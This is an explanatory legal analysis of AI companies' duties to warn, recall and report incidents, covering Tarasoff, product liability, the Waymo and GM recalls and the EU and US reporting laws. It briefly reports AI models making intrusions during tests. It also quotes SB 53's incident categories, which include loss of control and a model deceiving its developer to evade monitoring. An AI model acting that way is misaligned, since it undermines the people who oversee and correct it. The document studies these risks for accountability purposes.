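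| Gavalas | At the first of 38 flags | Within the five weeks of flags | Never, unless an employee read the chats |
| Van Rootselaar's first account | June 2025 | June 2025 | June 2025 |
| Van Rootselaar's second account | At its first flag, if there was one | When a reasonable review of any flag would have identified her | After the shooting |

All three answers give the same date for the first account, because employees reviewed it. OpenAI therefore cannot claim it did not know what that account contained. It can still argue that violent talk did not amount to a plan, and that it had no legal duty to tell anyone.

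### The duty to protect in *Tarasoff*

American law generally does not require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence, even when they know about the danger. An exception applies to people with a *special relationship* to the dangerous person or the victim. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that psychotherapists have such a relationship with their patients.

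Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, revealed that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. His therapists alerted the campus police, who questioned him, found him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. The court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim once they determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence.

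The campus police also knew about the threat, but the court held that they had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar. So even if a flag gives an AI company knowledge of a threat, that alone does not create a duty to warn.

According to Lior, 29 states now require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, and another 17 permit them to disclose threats. Since 1985, a California statute has made therapists liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

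OpenAI denies that developing ChatGPT gives it a therapist's duty to warn, and its case is strong in several respects. A therapist has professional training and a limited number of patients, while an AI company has hundreds of millions of users and may know little about them beyond what they type. Many violent conversations name no victim, and even trained therapists find it hard to predict violence.

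The argument for extending the duty is that an AI company may be the only one that knows of a serious threat and may be able to act on it. Lior favours a narrow duty that covers only conversations classifiers have flagged. She adds that a warning would breach confidence less than it does in therapy, because software companies owe their users weaker duties of confidentiality. Those legal duties are weaker, but users may confide in a chatbot because they expect privacy. OpenAI has cited users' privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police, according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*.

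In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of Van Rootselaar's chat logs on December 3. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. Even where the act does apply, it lets a provider tell the authorities about an emergency involving a danger of death. Corley was deciding whether court records should stay secret and did not rule on whether OpenAI should have called the police.

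A court would probably find it easier to impose a duty in the Tumbler Ridge case than in one where no employee had seen the flag, because people at OpenAI considered the danger and decided what to do. The court might also not need *Tarasoff*, because the special relationship matters when the complaint is a failure to protect. If the plaintiffs prove that ChatGPT's answers helped Van Rootselaar prepare, they can rely on the ordinary duty not to create a risk.

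Plaintiffs would still have to prove causation. The doctors in *Tarasoff* called the police, and the killing happened anyway. British Columbia needs evidence that the RCMP would have acted on a report in June 2025, and that this would have prevented the attack the following February.

A company can also suspend an account instead of telling the police. In April 2026 a California judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended after his former girlfriend sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Suspension reveals nothing to outsiders, so a company can use it on weaker evidence, but it is easy to get around, as Van Rootselaar's second account shows.

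Laws on AI incidents may not cover a failure to pass on a warning. Gomez and colleagues tested criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. They excluded the Tumbler Ridge case under those criteria because they considered AI a possible way to detect the danger rather than a cause of it. Proof that ChatGPT helped with the attack would undermine that classification.

### Whether looking creates liability

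Suppose a dangerous user talks to chatbots from two companies. The first company runs a classifier, and its investigators discuss the user by email before deciding not to call the police. The second company doesn't monitor its users' conversations. After an attack, the victims' lawyers can show a jury the first company's emails, but the second company has none. Critics conclude that the law punishes companies for monitoring.

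In a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is much harder to use for the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because OpenAI had reviewed and banned the shooter's account.

The usual reply is that the second company has constructive notice of whatever careful monitoring would have revealed. This works well when the company's own product causes the harm, because the company then owes a duty of care anyway. It works less well when a user commits violence, because constructive notice does not create a duty, and without a special relationship the second company may have had no obligation to monitor.

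Lior recognises that a broad duty could encourage companies to stop monitoring, but expects courts to reject wilful blindness when serious harm is already occurring. That may be too optimistic, because the doctrine requires a belief that a particular fact is highly probable. A company that never monitors knows that some of its users are dangerous, but does not suspect any particular one. The doctrine would apply more easily to a company that switched off its classifier after a run of alarming flags.

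A duty limited to flagged conversations would give companies more reason to avoid monitoring, because they could escape the duty by flagging less. The law would also have to require a reasonable system for detecting danger. Companies do have other reasons to monitor, including preventing harm and avoiding lawsuits.

The same problem arises when a company searches its old records. Anthropic reviewed its own logs, found three intrusions its models had made during tests, and disclosed them. On August 10, 2026, Casar (2026) and 21 other members of Congress responded by asking when Anthropic had learned of each incident, whether it had been monitoring the models at the time, and whether anyone had warned it of the risk. They also asked why Irregular, the outside firm that helped run the tests, had not detected the intrusions.

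In a second letter, on September 2, Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions. He asked whether anyone at either company had seen unusual activity before July 23, when the review began, including unexpected traffic leaving the test environments. He also asked whether the companies had collected network logs, and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them".

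These demands are political, but they cover much of what a negligence lawyer would ask. If an employee saw the traffic, Anthropic or Irregular may have had actual notice. If the logs existed and nobody read them, the dispute would be about constructive notice. Casar's question about responsibility bears on whether the companies took reasonable care. Anthropic might truthfully answer that reading the logs was nobody's job, which would help it deny actual notice but make it harder to show that it took reasonable care.

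## Duties to warn and recall after a product is sold

A company that knows, or should know, that a product it has sold is dangerous may have a *post-sale duty* to warn people about it or repair it. American tort law often requires a warning but rarely a recall. Safety statutes require companies to report certain dangers to an authority, sometimes within a day. Judges and lawmakers developed most of these rules for products like toys, cars and pacemakers, which the seller could not change remotely.

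### The duty to warn

The best-known statement of the duty to warn is section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. A Restatement is a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, and courts are free to follow it or not. The institute approved this one in May 1997, and Henderson, Patterson and colleagues (1997) reprinted its rules in *Restatement Third, Torts*. Under section 10, a seller is liable for harm that results from its failure to warn if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. A reasonable seller would do so if four conditions are all met:

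1. The seller knows or should know of a substantial risk that the product will injure people or damage property.
2. The seller can identify the people who need the warning and can reasonably assume that they do not know about the risk.
3. The warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of giving the warning.

Reed Smith (1998), a law firm, pointed out that the duty to warn after a sale covers risks nobody knew about when the product was sold. The words "should know" extend the duty to risks the seller didn't know about but reasonably should have, which lawyers call constructive notice. But constant monitoring of products in use is too burdensome for most sellers, according to the Restatement's commentary, though a seller with good reason to suspect a serious risk may have to investigate. Makers of prescription drugs and medical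 devices have a continuing duty to look for new risks.

States differ on these duties. In New Jersey, the duty to warn covers dangers that a seller discovers or reasonably should discover after the sale, according to Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*. A Pennsylvania appeals court declined to adopt section 10 in a case about a refrigeration system from 1964. The system's maker had later begun to recommend a part for it but had not told the owner.

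### Why tort law rarely requires a recall

Section 11 of the Restatement is much narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order under a statute or regulation specifically requires the recall, or if the seller has chosen to start one. In both cases, the claimant must also show that the seller handled the recall carelessly. The defence-side lawyer who blogs as Bexis (2024) considers a general duty to recall one of the most thoroughly discredited ideas in tort law.

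The usual argument against letting courts require recalls is that a recall costs far more than a warning, and a manufacturer might have to replace every older model whenever it designed a safer one. A safety agency can also weigh the costs and benefits for all owners at once, while a jury sees one injured person. Courts hold voluntary recalls to a standard of care because owners may rely on them. For example, someone who hears that a company is fixing its heaters may stop worrying about their own.

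Section 11 does not protect a seller from other claims. The heater company may still have to pay because the heater was defective when sold, or because the company gave no warning.

### When the seller runs the product

Suppose a company sells plastic dosing spoons through pharmacies and learns a year later that some have the wrong markings. It doesn't know who bought them, so the second and third conditions of section 10 may not be met, however serious the risk. In contrast, the medicine service described earlier, which gave 400 doses that were about 2.2 times too high, may be able to reach the people affected. If parents have accounts, the logs show which of them received a wrong dose, and its operator can message them within minutes at almost no cost. The operator could then dispute only the first condition, that it knew or should have known of the risk.

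Users still need the warning after the software is fixed. The fix prevents new wrong doses, but a parent who wrote one down on day 30 may go on using it.

The argument against a duty to recall is also weaker for a hosted product. The company can switch off a feature or restore the previous version for everyone at once, without having to track down or ship anything. This can still be expensive if hospitals and other companies have built their own systems around the feature. But the main drawback is the loss of the service, so suspending it for a day is easier to justify than suspending it for a year.

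A post-sale duty may not fit a hosted product, because the seller never hands the product over. When the medicine service answers a question on day 20, the company is arguably supplying something new. If two pharmacists complained on day 15, a family could claim that the company carelessly gave out a dose it should by then have known was wrong. Section 11 would not limit that claim, which is ordinary negligence. The company could reply that it provides a service rather than a product, since the Restatement defines products mainly as tangible goods. (In *Garcia*, the judge treated a chatbot app as a product for some claims and not for others.) But this would not help the company much, because suppliers of services also have to take reasonable care.

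Two kinds of AI company are closer to the spoon seller. A provider that sells a screening program to employers cannot identify the applicants the program rejects, so the employers would have to warn them. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, may not know who has downloaded them and cannot change their copies.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

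The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) settles several of these questions for products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. A directive from 1985 continues to govern older products. An AI service already running on the 2026 date can come under the new rules later, because a substantial modification counts as a new product, even if it results from a software update or the system's own learning.

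Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on the user's device or on the company's servers. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes that the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software that its developers do not supply commercially. If a company builds a medicine service on another company's model and a defect in the model injures a child, the family can sue both companies. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the maker of a defective component is liable along with the manufacturer that integrated it.

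The family has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove notice, because liability is strict. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Discrimination and purely financial losses are not enough by themselves, so a job applicant wrongly rejected by a screening program would need other laws.

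Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. The new directive removes this defence for defects in software, in updates, or due to a lack of updates needed for safety, if these are within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself or through someone else. The provider of a hosted model therefore remains responsible as long as it runs the model. A company that sells software for a home device may also remain responsible for years, though not for an update that the owner refuses to install.

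**Disclosure of evidence.** If a claimant presents enough facts to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must take trade secrets into account. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. This should help someone who knows only that a chatbot gave them bad advice, while the company has the logs and test results.

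A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective and depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the manufacturer knew. The relevant period includes the time when the product remains in the manufacturer's control. In the medicine service example, a simple program could have found the overdoses on the first day, so the company could not use this defence even though nobody there had read the logs.

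The defence is harder to apply to a model that fails only on a rare combination of words. A provider could argue that no known test would have found the failure. Germany's highest civil court rejected a similar argument in 1995, under the old directive, after a reused mineral water bottle exploded and injured a child. Perhaps no inspection could have found the tiny crack in that bottle, but producers knew that reused bottles could have such cracks. Providers likewise know that language models sometimes give wrong answers. If courts follow the German reasoning, the defence will succeed only for kinds of failure that nobody had yet imagined. Some member states have never allowed the defence, and the new directive lets them continue to exclude it.

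The directive also allows for harms that take a long time to discover. Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear, even if the victim hasn't yet noticed the harm.

The directive only determines who pays for harm, so it doesn't require a company to repair or recall anything. If a manufacturer has reason to believe a consumer product is dangerous, a separate law, the General Product Safety Regulation, requires it to correct, withdraw or recall the product and to inform the authorities immediately.

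### What starts the clock under US safety laws

Section 10 of the Restatement gives no deadline for a warning, but US safety laws set precise deadlines for reports to regulators. The laws differ most in what a company must know before the time starts to run.

| Rule | Duty trigger | Whose knowledge counts | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products (16 CFR 1115) | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a defect could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | Any employee likely to understand its importance; also what due care would have revealed | 24 hours, after an investigation of normally up to 10 working days |
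| Vehicle defects (49 CFR 573) | A determination that a defect is related to safety | The manufacturer's, including what it should have determined | 5 working days |
| Crashes of automated vehicles (Standing General Order) | Notice of a serious crash | Anything the company has heard from any source, even if unverified | 5 days |
| Medical devices (21 CFR 803) | Information that reasonably suggests that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to if it happened again | Any employee | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |

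The rule for consumer products allows the least delay. In its interpretation of the rule, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, 2019) tells companies not to wait for an injury or for certainty before reporting a possible hazard. They can report while denying that the product is defective, and they don't need to know the cause. In one of CPSC's examples, a garage fan is supposed to switch on when carbon monoxide reaches a dangerous level but doesn't. The fan is defective even though nobody knows why it fails.

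A company that is unsure whether it must report may investigate, normally for no more than ten working days. CPSC then treats it as knowing everything a diligent investigation would have found, even if it did not investigate. CPSC also allows about five working days for information to get from an employee who understands it to the person responsible for reporting. The law covers physical goods, so it would apply to a talking toy that contains a language model, but probably not to a chatbot on a website.

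Medical device makers have longer to report, but their duty can begin before anyone is harmed. They must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. It is less clear how this applies to diagnostic AI, because a malfunction means a failure to meet specifications or perform as intended. A program specified to find 95% of tumours may still be meeting its specifications when it misses one. The missed tumour could still be reportable if it contributed to a serious injury, but someone would first have to discover it.

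The five-day deadline for devices applies when events show that the maker must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. For this deadline, a maker is treated as knowing only what certain managers, and the staff who handle injury reports, know. A maker that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must also tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within ten working days. Medmarc's *Post-Sale Duties* cautions that complying with the FDA's requirements may be no defence to a product liability claim.

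Under the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) rule *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), a vehicle manufacturer has five working days to report a defect, counted only from when the manufacturer or NHTSA determines that the defect is related to safety. The rule doesn't limit how long the manufacturer may take to decide this.

NHTSA collects reports of automated vehicle crashes under a separate order, which it last amended in June 2025. Companies have five days to report the more serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian. In January 2026, a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, struck a child near a school in California. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). Companies do not have to judge whether the car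 was defective, but the order covers only crashes, so they do not have to report a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

### How General Motors put off a decision

General Motors (GM) showed how long a company can take to determine that a defect exists. In 2002 a GM engineer approved an ignition switch that turned more easily than the company's specification allowed, and GM put it into small cars such as the Chevrolet Cobalt. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the switch while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and power steering and disabled the airbags.

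GM had received reports of cars stalling by 2004. Its engineers investigated, rejected possible repairs as too slow or expensive, and classified the problem as a customer convenience issue. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM later hired to investigate, found that they had not understood how the fault affected the airbags. In 2006 the engineer responsible for the ignition switch approved a stronger version without giving it a new part number. GM investigators then spent years trying to explain why only the older cars had the fault. In 2013 an expert working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt discovered that the switch had changed.

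GM decided on a recall on January 31, 2014, and told NHTSA a week later, which met the deadline if counted from that decision. But in a settlement that May, GM admitted that it had not reported the defect in time and paid $35 million, then the highest penalty available. In a later agreement with prosecutors, it accepted that some of its staff had known since the spring of 2012 that the ignition switch could stop airbags from working, and it paid another $900 million. The recall eventually covered about 2.6 million cars, and GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

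The law did not allow GM to wait. In 1983, in another case against GM, a federal court ruled that a manufacturer cannot avoid its duty by declining to reach a conclusion. The duty also applies if the manufacturer should have determined that there was a defect. But a regulator can usually prove this only after it has obtained the company's internal documents, and by then the delay is over.

Those documents may also be unclear. In a 2008 presentation cited in NHTSA's settlement, GM told employees to avoid certain words in their reports. Instead of "defect", for example, they could write that a part did not perform to design. Such advice protects a company in court but makes it harder for a manager to see that a report is about safety.

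CPSC's rules do not apply to cars, but if they did, GM would have had to report much earlier. Engines were cutting out on the road, and as with the garage fan, the company would not have needed to know the cause before reporting the problem. The engineers' only argument against reporting would have been that stalling was not a serious risk.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo's recall of December 2025 was much faster, and the company fixed the fault before it decided to issue a recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's account. Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly classified themselves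 as blocking it, and drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

| Date (2025) | What happened | Days since first known event |
|---|---|---|
| September 22 | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it | 0 |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation | 25 |
| October | Waymo's engineers identify the fault | 9–39 |
| October 30 | A Waymo safety committee orders an urgent fix | 38 |
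| November 5–17 | Waymo updates all 3,067 cars | 44–56 |
| December 2 | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall | 71 |
| December 8 | NHTSA receives the recall report | 77 |

Waymo says it found the first event through its own monitoring. NHTSA learned of the problem from a news report about a Waymo car that drove around a school bus in Atlanta on the same day, September 22, while children were getting off. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged it highly likely that there had been other such events, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

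Waymo connects the fault with 12 traffic citations issued for incidents between September 25 and November 14. Its fleet was driving two million miles a week, which works out to one citation for every 1.2 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need to drive about 3.6 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such event. No private test track could provide this, but Waymo's fleet drove that far in less than two weeks. School buses in Austin, Texas, have cameras that record passing cars, so a large share of incidents there was probably reported. Elsewhere, an incident might be recorded only in Waymo's logs.

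NHTSA's records differ on when the recall report arrived. The copy of its recall data in *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025) gives December 8, four working days after the decision. The form itself is dated December 10, which would be one day late.

Either way, the date of the decision matters more. By October 30, Waymo knew what the cars were doing and why, and considered it serious enough for a fix outside its normal schedule. If that had counted as determining a defect, the report would have been due on November 6. Instead, Waymo spent another month comparing the risk with that of human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. On November 24, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*) to ask whether it planned to file a recall.

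Waymo reasonably answers that not every software bug is a safety defect and that comparing its cars with human drivers helps to tell the difference. The delay also exposed nobody to the original fault, since every car had the update by November 17. Waymo owned all the cars, so it had no other owners to notify. But the public and the regulator waited longer than necessary for the company's explanation, and a recall report might have led outsiders to check sooner whether the fix worked.

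The Austin school district already had doubts, and in November it wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents. Five of them happened after Waymo sent the district a letter on November 5 reassuring it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet, but that cannot explain the incidents that followed in January. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, put the Austin total at 24, while Education Week (2026) put it at 23 and reported another nine in Atlanta since May 2025. The Atlanta count starts three months before the faulty release, so that release may not have been the only cause.

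One of the January incidents had a different cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. On the morning of January 12, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a message asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus. The recall had corrected the software fault that made cars move off, but a car could still pass a stopped school bus if a person gave it wrong advice.

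On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had been adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The weekly rate could still have fallen, because the period after the fix was much longer. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 21 in the roughly 36 school weeks since, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about three quarters. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual change. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

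The Austin district had asked for a simpler remedy, keeping the cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. By late January Waymo had not agreed, and the district repeated its request. Waymo has since used similar restrictions for other faults. After its cars drove into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by April 20, 2026, before it had a permanent repair (NHTSA, 2026). It also restricted freeway driving after cars entered closed construction zones. Waymo could impose these limits itself, whereas a manufacturer that has sold its cars can only ask the owners not to drive them.

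Closed lanes were still a problem in November 2026, when Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice, once because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and once because they had not stayed stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

### Early recalls of AI medical devices

A study of medical devices provides a broader picture of how soon AI products need correcting. For *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, researchers took the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and looked for recalls of each. They also measured the time from authorisation to the start of the recall. MedTech Dive reports the main results:

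- 60 of the devices, or about 6%, had been the subject of 182 recall events in total.
- About 43% of the recalls took place within a year of authorisation.
- The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delay or loss of function.

The 43% is a share of the 182 recalls, not of the 60 devices. The devices averaged about three recalls each, and one problem can lead to several recalls, so the total does not represent 182 separate faults.

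The share of recalls that come early is also likely to fall as the devices get older. Many of the devices were recent, and one that the FDA authorised a year before the data were collected cannot yet have had a recall in its third year. This is another case of right truncation. The study's survival curve is a better guide because it estimates the share of devices with no recall at each age and accounts for those followed for only a short time.

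The time from authorisation to recall also does not measure detection latency. An update may introduce a fault ten months after authorisation and lead to a recall a month later, or a fault may harm patients from the first day and go unnoticed for years. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need the date of the first harm, which recall records often omit.

In the *JAMA Health Forum* study, devices without clinical validation, meaning tests of how well they work for patients, were also more likely to be recalled. Most AI devices reach the market by being similar enough to an existing device, a route that usually does not require a clinical trial. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence*, a separate study of 903 devices, also found that recalls were more likely when information about clinical studies was missing. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025)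 that it could not confirm the numbers in the *JAMA Health Forum* study.

Better testing before release would plausibly catch some diagnostic errors, but these comparisons do not prove that a lack of testing caused the recalls. Companies that run clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways. Devices that more hospitals use also have more chances to fail and more people who might report a failure.

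## AI incident reporting laws and what starts their clocks

Recall laws apply to products such as cars, toys and medical devices, so a hosted chatbot or an AI agent under test can do harm without triggering their reporting deadlines. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed reporting laws specifically for AI. Their deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, but a company must report an event only if it fits the law's definition. The clock starts only once the company has a certain kind of knowledge, which each law describes in different words.

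### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has a category of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or control a safety feature of a machine. Article 73 requires their providers to report any "serious incident" to the authorities of the country where it happened. According to DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, this means an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these results:

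- someone's death, or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm Hunton reports that the European Commission's draft guidance counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions. A screening program that unlawfully rejects women could therefore cause a serious incident without breaking down or injuring anyone.

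Article 73 requires a provider to report an incident immediately after it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". In any event, the provider must report within 15 days of when it "becomes aware" of the incident, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. That limit shortens to ten days if someone has died, and to two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or there is a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it "suspects" that its system was the cause.

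Taylor Wessing (2025), also a law firm, reads the deadlines as starting only when the provider knows of the event and sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it. This reading is generous to providers, because the text ties the 15 days to awareness alone. But the definition of a serious incident gives it some support, because an event qualifies only if the AI system led to the harm. A provider that has heard of a death but has no idea its system was involved is arguably not yet aware of a serious incident.

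The clock can also start, "where applicable", when the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The article does not explain that phrase. If a hospital learned of an incident and took 12 days to tell the provider, the provider might have only three days left to report it.

A provider may send an incomplete report first and the rest later. It must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This could make a cautious company slow to repair a fault, although it can usually keep a copy of the faulty version. After receiving the report, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. Fines for failing to report can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

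### Whether Article 73 applies yet

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force (A&O Shearman, 2026) and delayed the obligations for high-risk systems. The leasing industry association Leaseurope gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products.

Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from those obligations, so it may formally have applied since August, but this probably changes little in practice. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, describes the postponed provisions as "defining the legal framework for high-risk AI systems". Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so it covers no one until that framework applies. A careful provider might report anyway, but an authority would struggle to fine one for not reporting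 before December 2027.

The Commission's guidance also appears to be still in draft. The Act required the Commission to issue it by August 2, 2025. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) reports that the Commission published a draft on September 26 and took comments until November 7.

The Omnibus also changed who will receive some of the reports. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission's AI Office will be the only supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it will receive the serious incident reports about them.

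### The EU code of practice for general-purpose models

Another part of the Act already applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of these models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission gained the power to fine them on August 2, 2026.

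The Act does not say how many days "undue delay" is. The numbers come from a code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists its limits for a first report, which run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
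- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

Article 73 has no equivalent of the five-day category, which is the one most likely to cover the AI agents' break-ins of 2026.

The first report covers what the company knows about the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and its own response. Updates follow every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The final report must include a root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. A company may therefore have to mention a near miss after a serious incident, but a near miss alone does not require a report.

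The Commission says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal is unsure whether this will hold in practice.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026 to developers of frontier models, which take more than 10^26 operations to train. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. If they discover that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face the law's civil penalties. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

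The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. Such a risk means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
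4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives large frontier developers 72 hours to report an incident after they learn of it, or learn enough to have a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that New York, California and Illinois (SB 315) define a critical safety incident identically.

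| Rule | Who reports | Event | What starts the clock | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | Provider, or sometimes deployer, "becomes aware" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Provider becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 to 15 days | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
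| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | "Discovering" the incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Learning of it, or "reasonable belief" | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What the trigger words change

Suppose an AI system causes a death that all of these laws cover. On day 0 a monitor raises an alert. An engineer first reads it on day 3 and suspects the system. By day 6 the company has enough evidence for a reasonable belief that the system caused the death, and on day 10 it confirms this.

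| Trigger | Clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| "Suspects" (Article 73, deaths) | Day 3 | Immediately |
| "Reasonable belief" (RAISE Act) | Day 6 | Day 9 |
| "Becomes aware" (Article 73, outer limit for deaths) | Day 10 | Day 20 |
| "Discovering" (SB 53) | Day 10 | Day 25 |

The last two starting dates are open to argument. European data protection authorities interpret "aware" in the EU's data breach rule as having a "reasonable degree of certainty", which the company might have had before day 10. SB 53 does not define "discovering". In disputes over deadlines for suing, California courts often treat people as having discovered whatever a reasonable investigation would have shown them, a form of inquiry notice. A court might hesitate to read SB 53 that broadly because it imposes penalties.

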